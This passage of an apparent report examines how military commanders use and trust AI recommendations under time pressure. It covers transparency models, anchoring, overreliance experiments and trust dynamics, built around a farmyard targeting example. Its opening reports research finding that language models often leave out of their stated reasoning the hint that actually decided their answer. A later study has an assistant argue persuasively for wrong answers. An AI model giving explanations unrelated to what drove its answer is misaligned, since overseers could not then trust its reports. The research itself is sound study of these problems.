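A busy commander is likely to read the answer and skip the pages of reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for telltale words such as "professor" in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint:

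| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers.

These percentages are uncertain. Judging the same reasoning a different way raised the 70 per cent in *Lie to Me* to 83. A word search cannot distinguish an admission from a passing mention. The prompts also told the models to select exactly one answer, so many replies may have been too short to mention anything else, which would make the 55.4 per cent partly a product of the exam format. Young's questions came from academic tests, and none of the models was doing targeting. Even so, the experiments give a commander good reason to doubt that a two-line justification includes whatever decided the answer.

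Young's method is more useful to a staff than the models' explanations. He learned what drove an answer by asking the question with and without the hint. An operator could test the farmyard recommendation the same way, by removing last week's informant report and running the agent again. If the recommendation changes, the report mattered, regardless of the agent's explanation. The method can miss a report that mattered, because removing it changes nothing if another report was enough to produce the same recommendation. Running the agent again also takes up some of the eight minutes.

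### The transparency model

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory took up the question of what an agent should display in 2014. Their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model adapts an older account of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which a person perceives what is there, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. The model has three levels:

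- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its goal, its current state and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers why, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainties.

The commander looking at the farmyard has the Level 1 information and a score. Level 2 would add that the agent linked the truck to a launch site and lost track of it for eleven minutes on the way. Level 3 would add the chance that the truck leaves before the missile arrives, and the likely damage to the house.

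*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model with people directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission the agent offered a preferred plan and a backup, and the preferred one was wrong in three of eight missions. Participants made better choices as the display included more of the model's levels. Their workload and response times did not rise, although earlier research had found that greater transparency increased both.

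More information does not always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Participants who saw the agent's reasons accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw none, and took no longer to decide. When the display also showed how old the agent's information was, participants again accepted more bad suggestions. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of the extra detail. A commander ought to know the age of the data, but "four hours old" doesn't help someone who doesn't know how quickly such information goes out of date, which commanders should learn in training.

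In both experiments, the researchers planted errors in simulated missions. In Mercado's, the agent made errors because it lacked outside information, such as a change in the commander's intent. A participant who had that information and could see the agent's reasoning was well placed to notice what the agent had missed. Officers would find it harder to catch an error in the reasoning itself, or to notice that a language model had filled a Level 2 display with plausible reasons unrelated to its answer. Chen's model specifies what to show but not how to check that the information shown is true.

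### Understanding through a staff

Commanders rarely work all this out alone. An intelligence officer knows the sources, an operator knows how the software tends to behave, a lawyer knows what the commander must establish before a strike, and the commander relies on what they report. Probasco and colleagues point out that a tool which summarises reports safely for a trained intelligence officer may be unsafe for a senior commander, who lacks the background to notice an omission or an invented fact.

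Farnell notes that teams can look at the same data and reach incompatible conclusions because they bring different assumptions, authorities and incentives to it. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a Ukrainian brigade intelligence officer near Bakhmut whose uncluttered display shows enemy markers with threat levels and confidence scores, while analysts at higher headquarters use the same software to look for broader patterns. The officer could easily read a marker as an enemy position when the analysts would take it only as something worth checking.

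The same thing could happen with the score of 91 in the farmyard. The operator knows that the score measures resemblance to pictures of launchers. The operations officer takes it for the probability that a launcher is there and starts arranging the strike. The lawyer sees the strike being arranged and assumes that intelligence has confirmed the target. When all three tell the commander they are content, the commander hears three confirmations, but they all rest on one score that two of the officers have misread.

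Caveats also get lost as a recommendation passes up to the commander. If a warning goes through three people and each passes it on four times out of five, it reaches the commander only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Time pressure probably makes each person more likely to omit it. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify and cross-check below the commander is quietly eroding.

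Farnell advises leaders to settle definitions, assumptions and decision rights before the tools speed everything up. He attributes the coalition's quick success against Iraq's command network in 1991 to this kind of shared understanding, which came from common doctrine and experience. One victory with many causes is weak evidence, but following the advice takes little time during an operation because the staff do the work beforehand.

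### Strategies nobody can follow

Hill and Blair doubt that people will be able to follow the reasons for the best recommendations, even with enough time and honest information. They argue that software that searches billions of possibilities is free of human rules of thumb, so its most original ideas will be the hardest for people to understand. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program played the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts at first dismissed its 37th move as a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. In war, a commander who insists on understanding every plan might reject the winning one and lose to an opponent who doesn't insist on this.

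Go is a poor guide to war. It has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and an undisputed winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. Military planners have far less to learn from. Probasco and colleagues report that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models other than those based on physics. People also remember AlphaGo's move 37 because it worked, but a baffling move that is bad looks much like a good one when it is played.

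Hill and Blair argue that tested reliability can stand in for insight. They recall General Sherman, who in 1863 thought Grant's plan to take Vicksburg was reckless but carried out his part because he knew and trusted Grant. For AI, they propose giving the same problem to several independently developed systems. The recommendation goes to the commander if the answers agree, and people investigate if they differ. The idea comes from artillery, where crews fire only when independently calculated firing data match.

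Reliability is a good substitute for understanding how a system reached its recommendation when the task recurs often and someone can score the results. For example, a commander does not need to follow the calculation that predicts where a ballistic missile will land. Reliability could also suffice for vehicle detection, with enough testing in the right terrain.

An agent's track record is less useful for judging an original strategy, because the record covers cases like those in the past and the appeal of the strategy is that it differs from them. There are also few campaign plans to judge by. An agent whose plans succeed 70 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row, so five straight victories would not show that its success rate is much higher than 70 per cent.

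Agreement between systems helps less than it seems. Suppose three systems are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each system's errors come from a shared database, all three will be wrong in about 5 per cent of cases, or 50 times as often. Three systems reading the same outdated file on Minab could all have approved the school as a target. The artillery check has the same limit, since matching calculations show that the shell will land where the crew intends, but not that anyone chose the right target.

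The proposal also works against the strategies it is meant to rescue. If an idea is so original that only one of the systems finds it, the systems will disagree, and the plan will go for review to the people who, according to Hill and Blair, cannot understand it.

A test record also covers only the version of the software that was tested. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the Pentagon now requires its organisations to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. In May 2026 it also increased the number of approved suppliers of such models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to test them. A commander who has spent six months learning where one model fails may have to start again with its replacement.

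## How people use AI advice when time runs short

A commander who has learned a system's weaknesses in advance still has to apply that knowledge to a particular recommendation before the deadline. Hawkins expects commanders in a hurry to act on advice they do not understand. Researchers have tested something close to this by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, and varying how long they had to use it. Their results mostly support Hawkins's expectation when the advice is the first answer a person sees. People who have already reached their own answer may instead stick to it when time is short.

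### Anchoring and adjustment

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people often make estimates by starting from an answer in front of them, the anchor, and adjusting it until it seems about right. People usually adjust too little, even when the anchor is arbitrary. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop at the first plausible answer, which is still between the anchor and the true value.

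An AI recommendation can act as an anchor. In the farmyard example, the commander reads "rocket launcher" before looking at the video. To reject that answer, the commander has to notice something that does not fit, such as people unloading hay from the vehicle, then think of another explanation and judge it more likely. A commander with an hour to spare might do all of this, but one with eight minutes and other decisions waiting may notice the hay and never follow it up.

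A commander anchored on AI advice may check it but stop too soon, while a commander with automation bias accepts the advice instead of checking it. In both cases, an observer would see a commander following bad advice. Extra time should help the first commander but do little for the second, who would not use it to check.

### A model of biased judgment

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this bias in a formula. They start from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence. For a choice between two answers, the rule multiplies three ratios, which measure how strongly the person's own evidence, the AI's advice and prior expectations favour one answer over the other. To describe people who weigh these things badly, the researchers raise each ratio to a power:

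**odds = (own evidence)^α × (AI advice)^β × (prior expectation)^γ**

An ideal reasoner would set all three powers to 1. A β greater than 1 means the person anchors on the advice, and a γ greater than 1 means they give too much weight to what they already expected, which is confirmation bias.

Suppose launchers and farm trucks are equally common in the area, so the prior ratio is 1. The agent is three times as likely to label a vehicle "launcher" if it is a launcher as if it is a farm truck, so the advice ratio is 3. The details the commander can see in the video, including the hay, are four times as likely if the vehicle is a farm truck as if it is a launcher, so the evidence ratio is ¼.

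| How the commander weighs things | Odds of a launcher | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in proportion (all powers 1) | ¼ × 3 × 1 = 0.75 | 43% | Reject |
| Too much weight on the advice (β = 2) | ¼ × 9 × 1 = 2.25 | 69% | Accept |
| Too little weight on the video (α = ½) | ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5 | 60% | Accept |

It doesn't take much to reverse the decision. Any β above about 1.26 is enough.

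The commander in the last row gives the advice the right weight but still gets the wrong answer, perhaps because there was only time to watch part of the video. An experimenter who records only whether people agreed with the AI cannot distinguish this commander from one who overweights the advice. Commanders in a hurry may be more like the one in the last row, and if so, warning them to trust the AI less would address the wrong problem.

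The formula has no term for time, so the researchers had to test separately the hypothesis that a deadline strengthens the anchor. The model also assumes that people choose whichever answer is more likely, but a commander should want much better odds than 69 per cent before firing a missile next to a farmhouse.

### What extra seconds did

For their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as the number of absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. The researchers told them the AI was 85 per cent accurate, but its predictions were right only 58 per cent of the time in the test that followed.

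The test covered 36 students in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight of the students, the AI had predicted the result correctly, but the researchers reversed the prediction before showing it to participants. Participants followed this wrong advice 52 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 33 per cent of the time when they had 25 seconds.

The effect is large, but the estimate is imprecise. Each person saw only two traps at each time limit, so each percentage is based on at most 94 answers. The estimated increase in the rejection rate was about one percentage point per extra second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

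The overall accuracy figure implies that the AI was wrong about seven of the other 28 students, or a quarter. Participants disagreed with it on these students only about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. The researchers explain this by saying that participants knew no more than the AI did about these cases. Extra seconds helped only people who already knew enough to recognise bad advice. A commander who could not check a recommendation even in a day is in the same position as the participants who lacked that knowledge.

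Even the first result calls for some caution. In a later experiment with 479 people, the researchers gave participants more time on cases where the AI was unsure, but the extra seconds alone made little difference to how people handled wrong advice.

### The alien puzzles

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that worked but treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, for an average accuracy of 0.70.

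Some participants had no advice. Others saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation with each puzzle. A third group saw them only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A mixed group got one of these three treatments at random on each puzzle. To create time pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one for a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Nothing happened to people who exceeded the suggested limit. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone gave the same answer as the AI and that answer was either wrong or second-best. This definition is broader than following wrong advice.

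In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, with a clock running in every other block. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance rose from 51 to 56 per cent under time pressure, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13 times in 100). However, people who had worked against the clock kept up their speed after the clock disappeared, so the blocks without clocks were not really free of pressure. If officers behave the same way, habits from fast exercises could persist even when they have an hour to decide.

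The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with clocks or without:

| Group | Accuracy, no clocks | Accuracy, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
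| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

This time, overreliance rose significantly among people who saw the advice first (p = 0.008). But accuracy under time pressure did not differ significantly among the three groups that received advice, and the advice-first group was the fastest.

Accuracy fell by only three points while overreliance rose by 18, partly because imperfect advice came up in just 40 per cent of puzzles. The rise therefore affected about seven puzzles in every 100. Half of the imperfect advice still earned half marks. The sharp drop in accuracy in the group without advice also suggests that people in a hurry would have got some of those seven wrong on their own.

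### When copying makes sense

Someone who copied every recommendation without reading the puzzle would have scored about 0.70, while people working alone against the clock scored 0.51. Copying would also have saved them most of their time. This fits an account that Rastogi and colleagues take from earlier research, in which people who stop an adjustment early are reasonably trading some accuracy for time.

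A quick check helps only if it catches more bad recommendations than it rejects good ones. If an agent makes 200 recommendations and gets 190 right, a commander who catches half of the ten bad ones prevents five errors, but does worse than one who accepts every recommendation if the check also leads to the rejection of more than five good ones, or one in 38. If the agent were right only 140 times, catching half of the 60 bad recommendations would prevent 30 errors, and the commander could wrongly reject up to 30 good ones, more than one in five, before accepting everything became the better policy. A rushed check probably catches fewer bad recommendations and rejects more good ones. The case for either checking properly or not checking at all therefore gets stronger as the system becomes more accurate.

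This argument assumes that the person knows how accurate the system is, but participants in the student experiment thought their AI was 85 per cent accurate when it was only 58 per cent accurate. The argument also treats all errors as equally bad, which is more reasonable for a task about alien medicine than for missile strikes.

A third assumption concerns how an organisation keeps score. At 41 seconds per puzzle, someone who saw the advice first could finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points. Someone who answered before seeing the advice would finish about 22 puzzles and earn about 17 points. Someone who copied all the advice at five seconds per puzzle would finish 240 and earn 168 points, but would also prescribe 48 wrong medicines. The Army's goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour would reward the same copying unless someone also counted the bad decisions.

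The averages also obscure differences between participants. Swaroop and colleagues split them into the half who overrelied more on the AI and the half who overrelied less. Under time pressure, the half who overrelied less did better than both the AI alone and people working alone, while the other half did no better than the AI alone. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten, but personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. A headquarters could therefore use a short exercise to learn which of its reviewers improve on the AI's results.

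### Instant and delayed advice

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) used a task much closer to military work, with funding from the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed a dim landscape from a moving drone. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, and participants had 2.5 seconds to press one button for a target or another for a non-target. The marker was red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it classified it as a non-target.

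A fast version of the AI gave its advice instantly and was right 78 per cent of the time, while a slow version took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time. When the advice was correct, participants were right 87.1 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 90.3 per cent with the slow one. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent with the fast AI and 61.1 per cent with the slow one. The researchers conclude that instant advice leads to "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own impression first.

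That may be true, but the experiment does not isolate timing, because the fast AI was also less accurate. People may rely more on a more accurate system, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of delay. But some participants using the slower AI may have pressed a button before the colour appeared, so its advice could not have misled them. A better test would pair each speed with each level of accuracy and record who answered early. The methods section also describes the blocks of trials inconsistently, in one place as divided by the AI's speed and in another as divided by workload.

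The researchers also simulated teams by combining the recorded answers of the same 17 people in every possible group of eight, giving each answer a weight based on response time. These teams reached 74 per cent accuracy when the fast AI gave wrong advice and 100 per cent when the slow AI did. The weighting must explain a good part of the 100 per cent result, since eight independent people who are each right 61 per cent of the time would reach only about 73 per cent by majority vote.

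The simulation illustrates a real danger. Analysts who all copy the same system share its errors, so copying may make sense for one hurried analyst but still deprive a headquarters of the benefit of having 20 analysts.

### Which answer comes first

A person's own first impression may lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave participants time to study each problem before the AI's suggestion appeared and separate time afterwards to make a final decision. Participants generally kept to their initial answers, but they followed the AI more often when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of initial study time depended on the task.

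Cao's result looks like the reverse of the student experiment, where more time led people to disagree with the AI. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* that the AI's answer came first in the student experiment, while participants in Cao's experiment gave their own answer first. In both experiments, people who were short of time stayed closer to the answer they had started with.

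The alien puzzles fit this explanation less well. Among people who answered before seeing the advice, overreliance rose slightly under time pressure, from 36 to 44 per cent, whereas a stronger attachment to their own answers should have lowered it. But these people were rushed both when they first answered and when they reconsidered. People who rush their first answer may have little confidence in it and give it up easily, even if they also have less time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues did not vary time pressure separately for the two stages, so their data cannot show whether this explains the rise.

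A shorter decision cycle could therefore cause either error in the farmyard. A commander who reads "rocket launcher" first may not have time to work out that the vehicle is a farm truck. One who glances at the video and decides it is a farm truck may not have time to take in a correct warning that it is a launcher, and so may let it get away.

Hawkins's worry applies best to targeting, where people are often looking at the farm only because the agent detected something there. In planning, commanders usually state their aim before the staff consult software, and many will already favour a course of action. Time pressure may make those commanders too slow to change their minds.

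### Specialists and longer tasks

Most of these participants were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues recruited 28 pathology specialists, most with over 15 years' experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates on screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

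Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could measure how far each person moved from their first estimate. A pathologist who first said 20 per cent, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 had moved halfway and scored 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The difference is small, and some of it may not reflect greater reliance on the AI. The measure counts any change from the first estimate, even one away from the AI's, so the score could also change if hurried estimates vary more.

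The researchers also counted how often wrong advice led a specialist to abandon a correct judgment about whether a sample was above or below 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it), but there were too few cases to establish much.

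The AI improved accuracy overall. Specialists who used it under the countdown missed the true figure by 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 points when they worked alone without a time limit. A commander might reasonably accept a little more anchoring in exchange for better accuracy.

Staff officers often have longer than ten seconds, though, and have to work from documents rather than images. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people, each playing a city councillor, either 10 or 30 minutes to decide whether to accept a company's offer and justify the decision in an essay based on seven documents. The company offered to deal with water pollution it had caused in exchange for an end to lawsuits. Some participants had a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at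 all.

When people had ten minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those who had it only for the first third scored 3.80 on average, and those who had it throughout scored 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those without it. With 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot tended to do better. The scoring mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents, which a chatbot can supply quickly, so the scores reflect how much material people collected more than how wisely they decided.

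Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start recalled less of the documents than those who never had it. The extra 20 minutes did little to improve their recall. Starting from the software's version of the material can therefore reduce people's understanding even when time isn't short. A slower decision cycle would not restore that understanding unless staff spent the extra time reading the sources.

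### From puzzles to command

Commanders probably also tend to stay near the first answer, since online workers do and, more weakly, so do specialists with long careers. But the size of the effect does not carry over, so an 18-point rise in overreliance on AI when prescribing for aliens is little help in estimating how many more bad strikes a hurried colonel would approve.

The puzzles in the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues contained everything needed to solve them, so a participant who doubted the AI could reread the rules. The researchers acknowledge that real decisions often depend on knowledge that is not on the screen. In the farmyard example, the decisive fact may be that the family has come home, which the display does not show. The experiments may understate how hard it is to reject bad advice in such cases.

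They may overstate it in another respect, because participants had to choose an answer for each case, while a commander can often keep the drone overhead and wait. The value of waiting depends on whether the deadline comes from events, such as a launcher being about to drive away, or from a headquarters' own hourly target.

Commanders also have more at stake than a small bonus. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people making diagnoses with AI support took longer when the researchers raised the stakes. Commanders would presumably slow down too, if they could. Time limits can matter even to people who work under them every day. In an experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, 35 emergency clinicians made more correct decisions about badly injured children when they had an AI summary and recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. Every case had a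 time limit, so the result shows that hurried experts can benefit from advice, but not how much hurry affected their use of it.

Danger causes a kind of stress that a countdown alone doesn't. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under high stress. They still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well, remembered less about the case and received lower overall ratings. Officers under such stress are likely to be worse at questioning an unfamiliar AI recommendation too, unless they have rehearsed doing so.

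Apart from the West Point study, few experiments on AI advice have used military participants. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments on similar civilian tasks. In one, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer errors in automated advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. In the other, people screening luggage X-rays did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9, whether or not they had an automated aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite the same luggage experiment as evidence that hurried people relied on the aid less. The two accounts could both be accurate, since people can follow a lot of bad advice and still follow less of it than they would with more time.

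Salatino and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants had either four or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a drone attack, with or without an AI recommendation. On a scale from −100 to 100, their sense of responsibility averaged 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and 71 when they had four seconds and 73 when they had 15. The researchers had predicted that time pressure would make participants rely more on the AI. They report how often participants attacked in each type of scenario, but not how often participants followed the AI's advice when it was wrong.

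## How trust in an AI system builds and breaks over repeated use

A commander may use the same agent every day for months, but most participants who worked on alien puzzles or student records under time pressure used their AI in only one session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers single sessions and so cannot show whether an effect lasts. Hawkins suggested that trust in a human-agent team may develop with time and experience. The studies that follow people over repeated decisions only partly support this. Trust often starts high, and experience corrects it mainly when people find out which advice was wrong.

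### Before the first recommendation

In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See published a review that has shaped how psychologists describe trust in machines. They wrote that trust involves vulnerability as well as uncertainty, because the person has something to lose. They argued that people base their trust on how well the system performs, how it works and what its designers built it to do.

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in machines into three kinds according to its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the person's self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, first from its reputation and later from using it.

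These influences can conflict. On the first day with a new agent, a commander may trust it less because they dislike computers, but more because they have heard that it found six launchers for a neighbouring brigade. With four other decisions waiting, they may also be tempted to let the agent decide. None of this is evidence of how well the agent can tell a launcher from a truck.

Trust is also hard to measure while it is changing. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) builds on Lee and See's work but measures trust only before and after use, because a questionnaire is difficult to answer in the middle of a task. Two measurements can miss a good deal. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students three times as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code:

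| Change in trust | After a first lesson | After extended use |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Fell | 16.9% | 36.6% |

A first meeting with the tool mostly raised trust, but longer use divided the students almost evenly.

### Trust as a running score

Guo and Yang (2020) describe how trust changes over repeated use with a formula in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. Participants could see only one of the two tasks at a time. The drones raised an alert when they detected a threat, and the experimenters set the drones' reliability at 70, 80 or 90 per cent. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials.

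The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Here α stands for good experience with the system and β for bad experience. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution:

**trust = α ÷ (α + β)**

Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The starting values represent whatever trust the person had beforehand. To see how this works, take a commander who starts with α and β both at 2, and for whom a success adds 1 and a failure adds 3:

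| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any use | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| One failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

One failure lowers trust so much partly because the commander gives failures three times the weight of successes. But even with equal weights, trust would have fallen from 0.86 to 0.80, while another success would have raised it only to 0.87. When the system's record is good, the commander learns more from a failure than from a success, so a sharp reaction to a failure is not by itself irrational.

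Guo and Yang fitted the model to the data and found that failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did. The average participant started with a favourable view of the drones. Trust stabilised over time, as the formula implies. In the example, a failure after 100 successes would lower trust only from 0.98 to 0.95.

The model's predictions missed participants' reported trust by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. The model learned from each person's first ten reports and then received a new report every ten trials. When the reports came only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

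Guo and Yang describe two groups who did not fit the pattern. Oscillators' trust rose and fell throughout, while disbelievers' trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. A headquarters that averaged its officers' trust ratings would not notice such people, though a disbeliever responsible for acting on warnings could reject every good one.

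Stable trust is not necessarily calibrated trust either. If an agent is right 90 per cent of the time, the commander in the example, who weights each failure three times as heavily as a success, would eventually settle at 0.75 (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.1)). Only someone who weighted successes and failures equally would settle at 0.90. The commander's lower figure may be reasonable, since a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy and a mistaken strike may well deserve more weight than a successful one. But stable trust shows only that the user has become used to the agent's record.

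### When errors come, and what repairs the damage

The formula depends only on the number of successes and failures, so a commander who saw the failure before the ten successes would also end up at 0.71. Studies of real users disagree about how order affects trust. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early errors reduce trust in an AI system more than later ones, even if the system performs accurately afterwards. A student experiment published by the Berlin University Alliance instead found higher trust when the error came early. How closely participants followed the advice did not differ, and the students suggested that many may not have noticed the errors.

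How people respond to an error also seems to depend on its source. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers made larger corrections after a poor AI forecast than after a poor forecast from a traditional statistical model, even when the two were equally accurate.

People's trust also depends on how an AI's error affected them. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants made a prediction, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. Learning the true result generally raised their trust on the next task, but trust fell when they had moved towards the AI's answer and become less accurate. A commander might therefore lose more trust over one bad recommendation that led to a strike than over several that the staff caught in time, although all of them are evidence of the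 system's accuracy.

*Wires Crossed in A Digital World* (Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways designers have tried to win trust back, including apologies, explanations, clearer expectations, requests for help and chances for users to give feedback. Pareek and colleagues (2024) note that making the system more accurate often fails to restore trust fully. Greater accuracy also helps only if users can tell that the system has improved, which they may not be able to do when it is more capable in the subject than they are.

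Whether a commander should trust an agent again after an error depends on why the error happened. Suppose the agent mistook a farm truck for a launcher because its tracking was interrupted on a wooded road. An accurate explanation of the failure would help the commander judge the next truck, but an apology would not. The commander could keep trusting the agent in open country and ask about gaps in the tracking whenever there are woods. Guo and Yang's model cannot represent this because it has a single trust score, and the commander now needs separate scores for open country and woods.

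### Learning without results

All of this assumes that the user knows which recommendations were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user doesn't. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students, half the time with others and never with the rest. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

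In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 others did not. These are the shares who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Assistant's record so far | Students who learned the results | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

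When students did not see the results, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Each student had been unsure about the fifth question, so some would have switched answers anyway, about 40 per cent by the researchers' estimate.

In their third experiment, the fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who learned the results, 67 per cent gave in to an assistant with a perfect record and 21 per cent to one that had always been wrong. Among those who did not, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

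The 67 per cent figure suggests that a good track record will not solve the problem. Those students had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, yet they gave up a right answer more often than students who knew nothing of its record. A commander can use evidence of reliability to estimate how often errors will occur, but not to identify which recommendations are wrong.

In the first conversation of Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, students who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. The researchers had expected students to be wary at first and to defer only once the assistant had proved itself. They conclude that people lose trust rather than gain it. The third experiment complicates that conclusion a little, since seeing the assistant proved right seems to have made students more willing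 to drop an answer they felt sure of.

In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, which is closer to a targeting system's label on a commander's screen than a conversation of several minutes would be. Hints persuaded 17 per cent of people, compared with 42 per cent for conversations, but the pattern was similar. When students saw results, they followed a reliable source of hints 25 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 6 per cent. When they did not, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent.

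People do not seem to learn much from advice they disbelieve either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines cases in which participants were at least 90 per cent sure of something, the AI contradicted them and they hardly changed their minds. They presumably thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. Yet on the next task, after adjustment for other differences, their shift towards its advice was less than one percentage point smaller than usual.

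### Why war is a poor teacher

Military users get few of the clear, immediate results that Jones's students had. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, compares armed forces with financial firms. A trading firm learns every day whether its software made money. Armed forces fight only occasionally, and the effects of a decision may take a long time to appear and are influenced by many other things.

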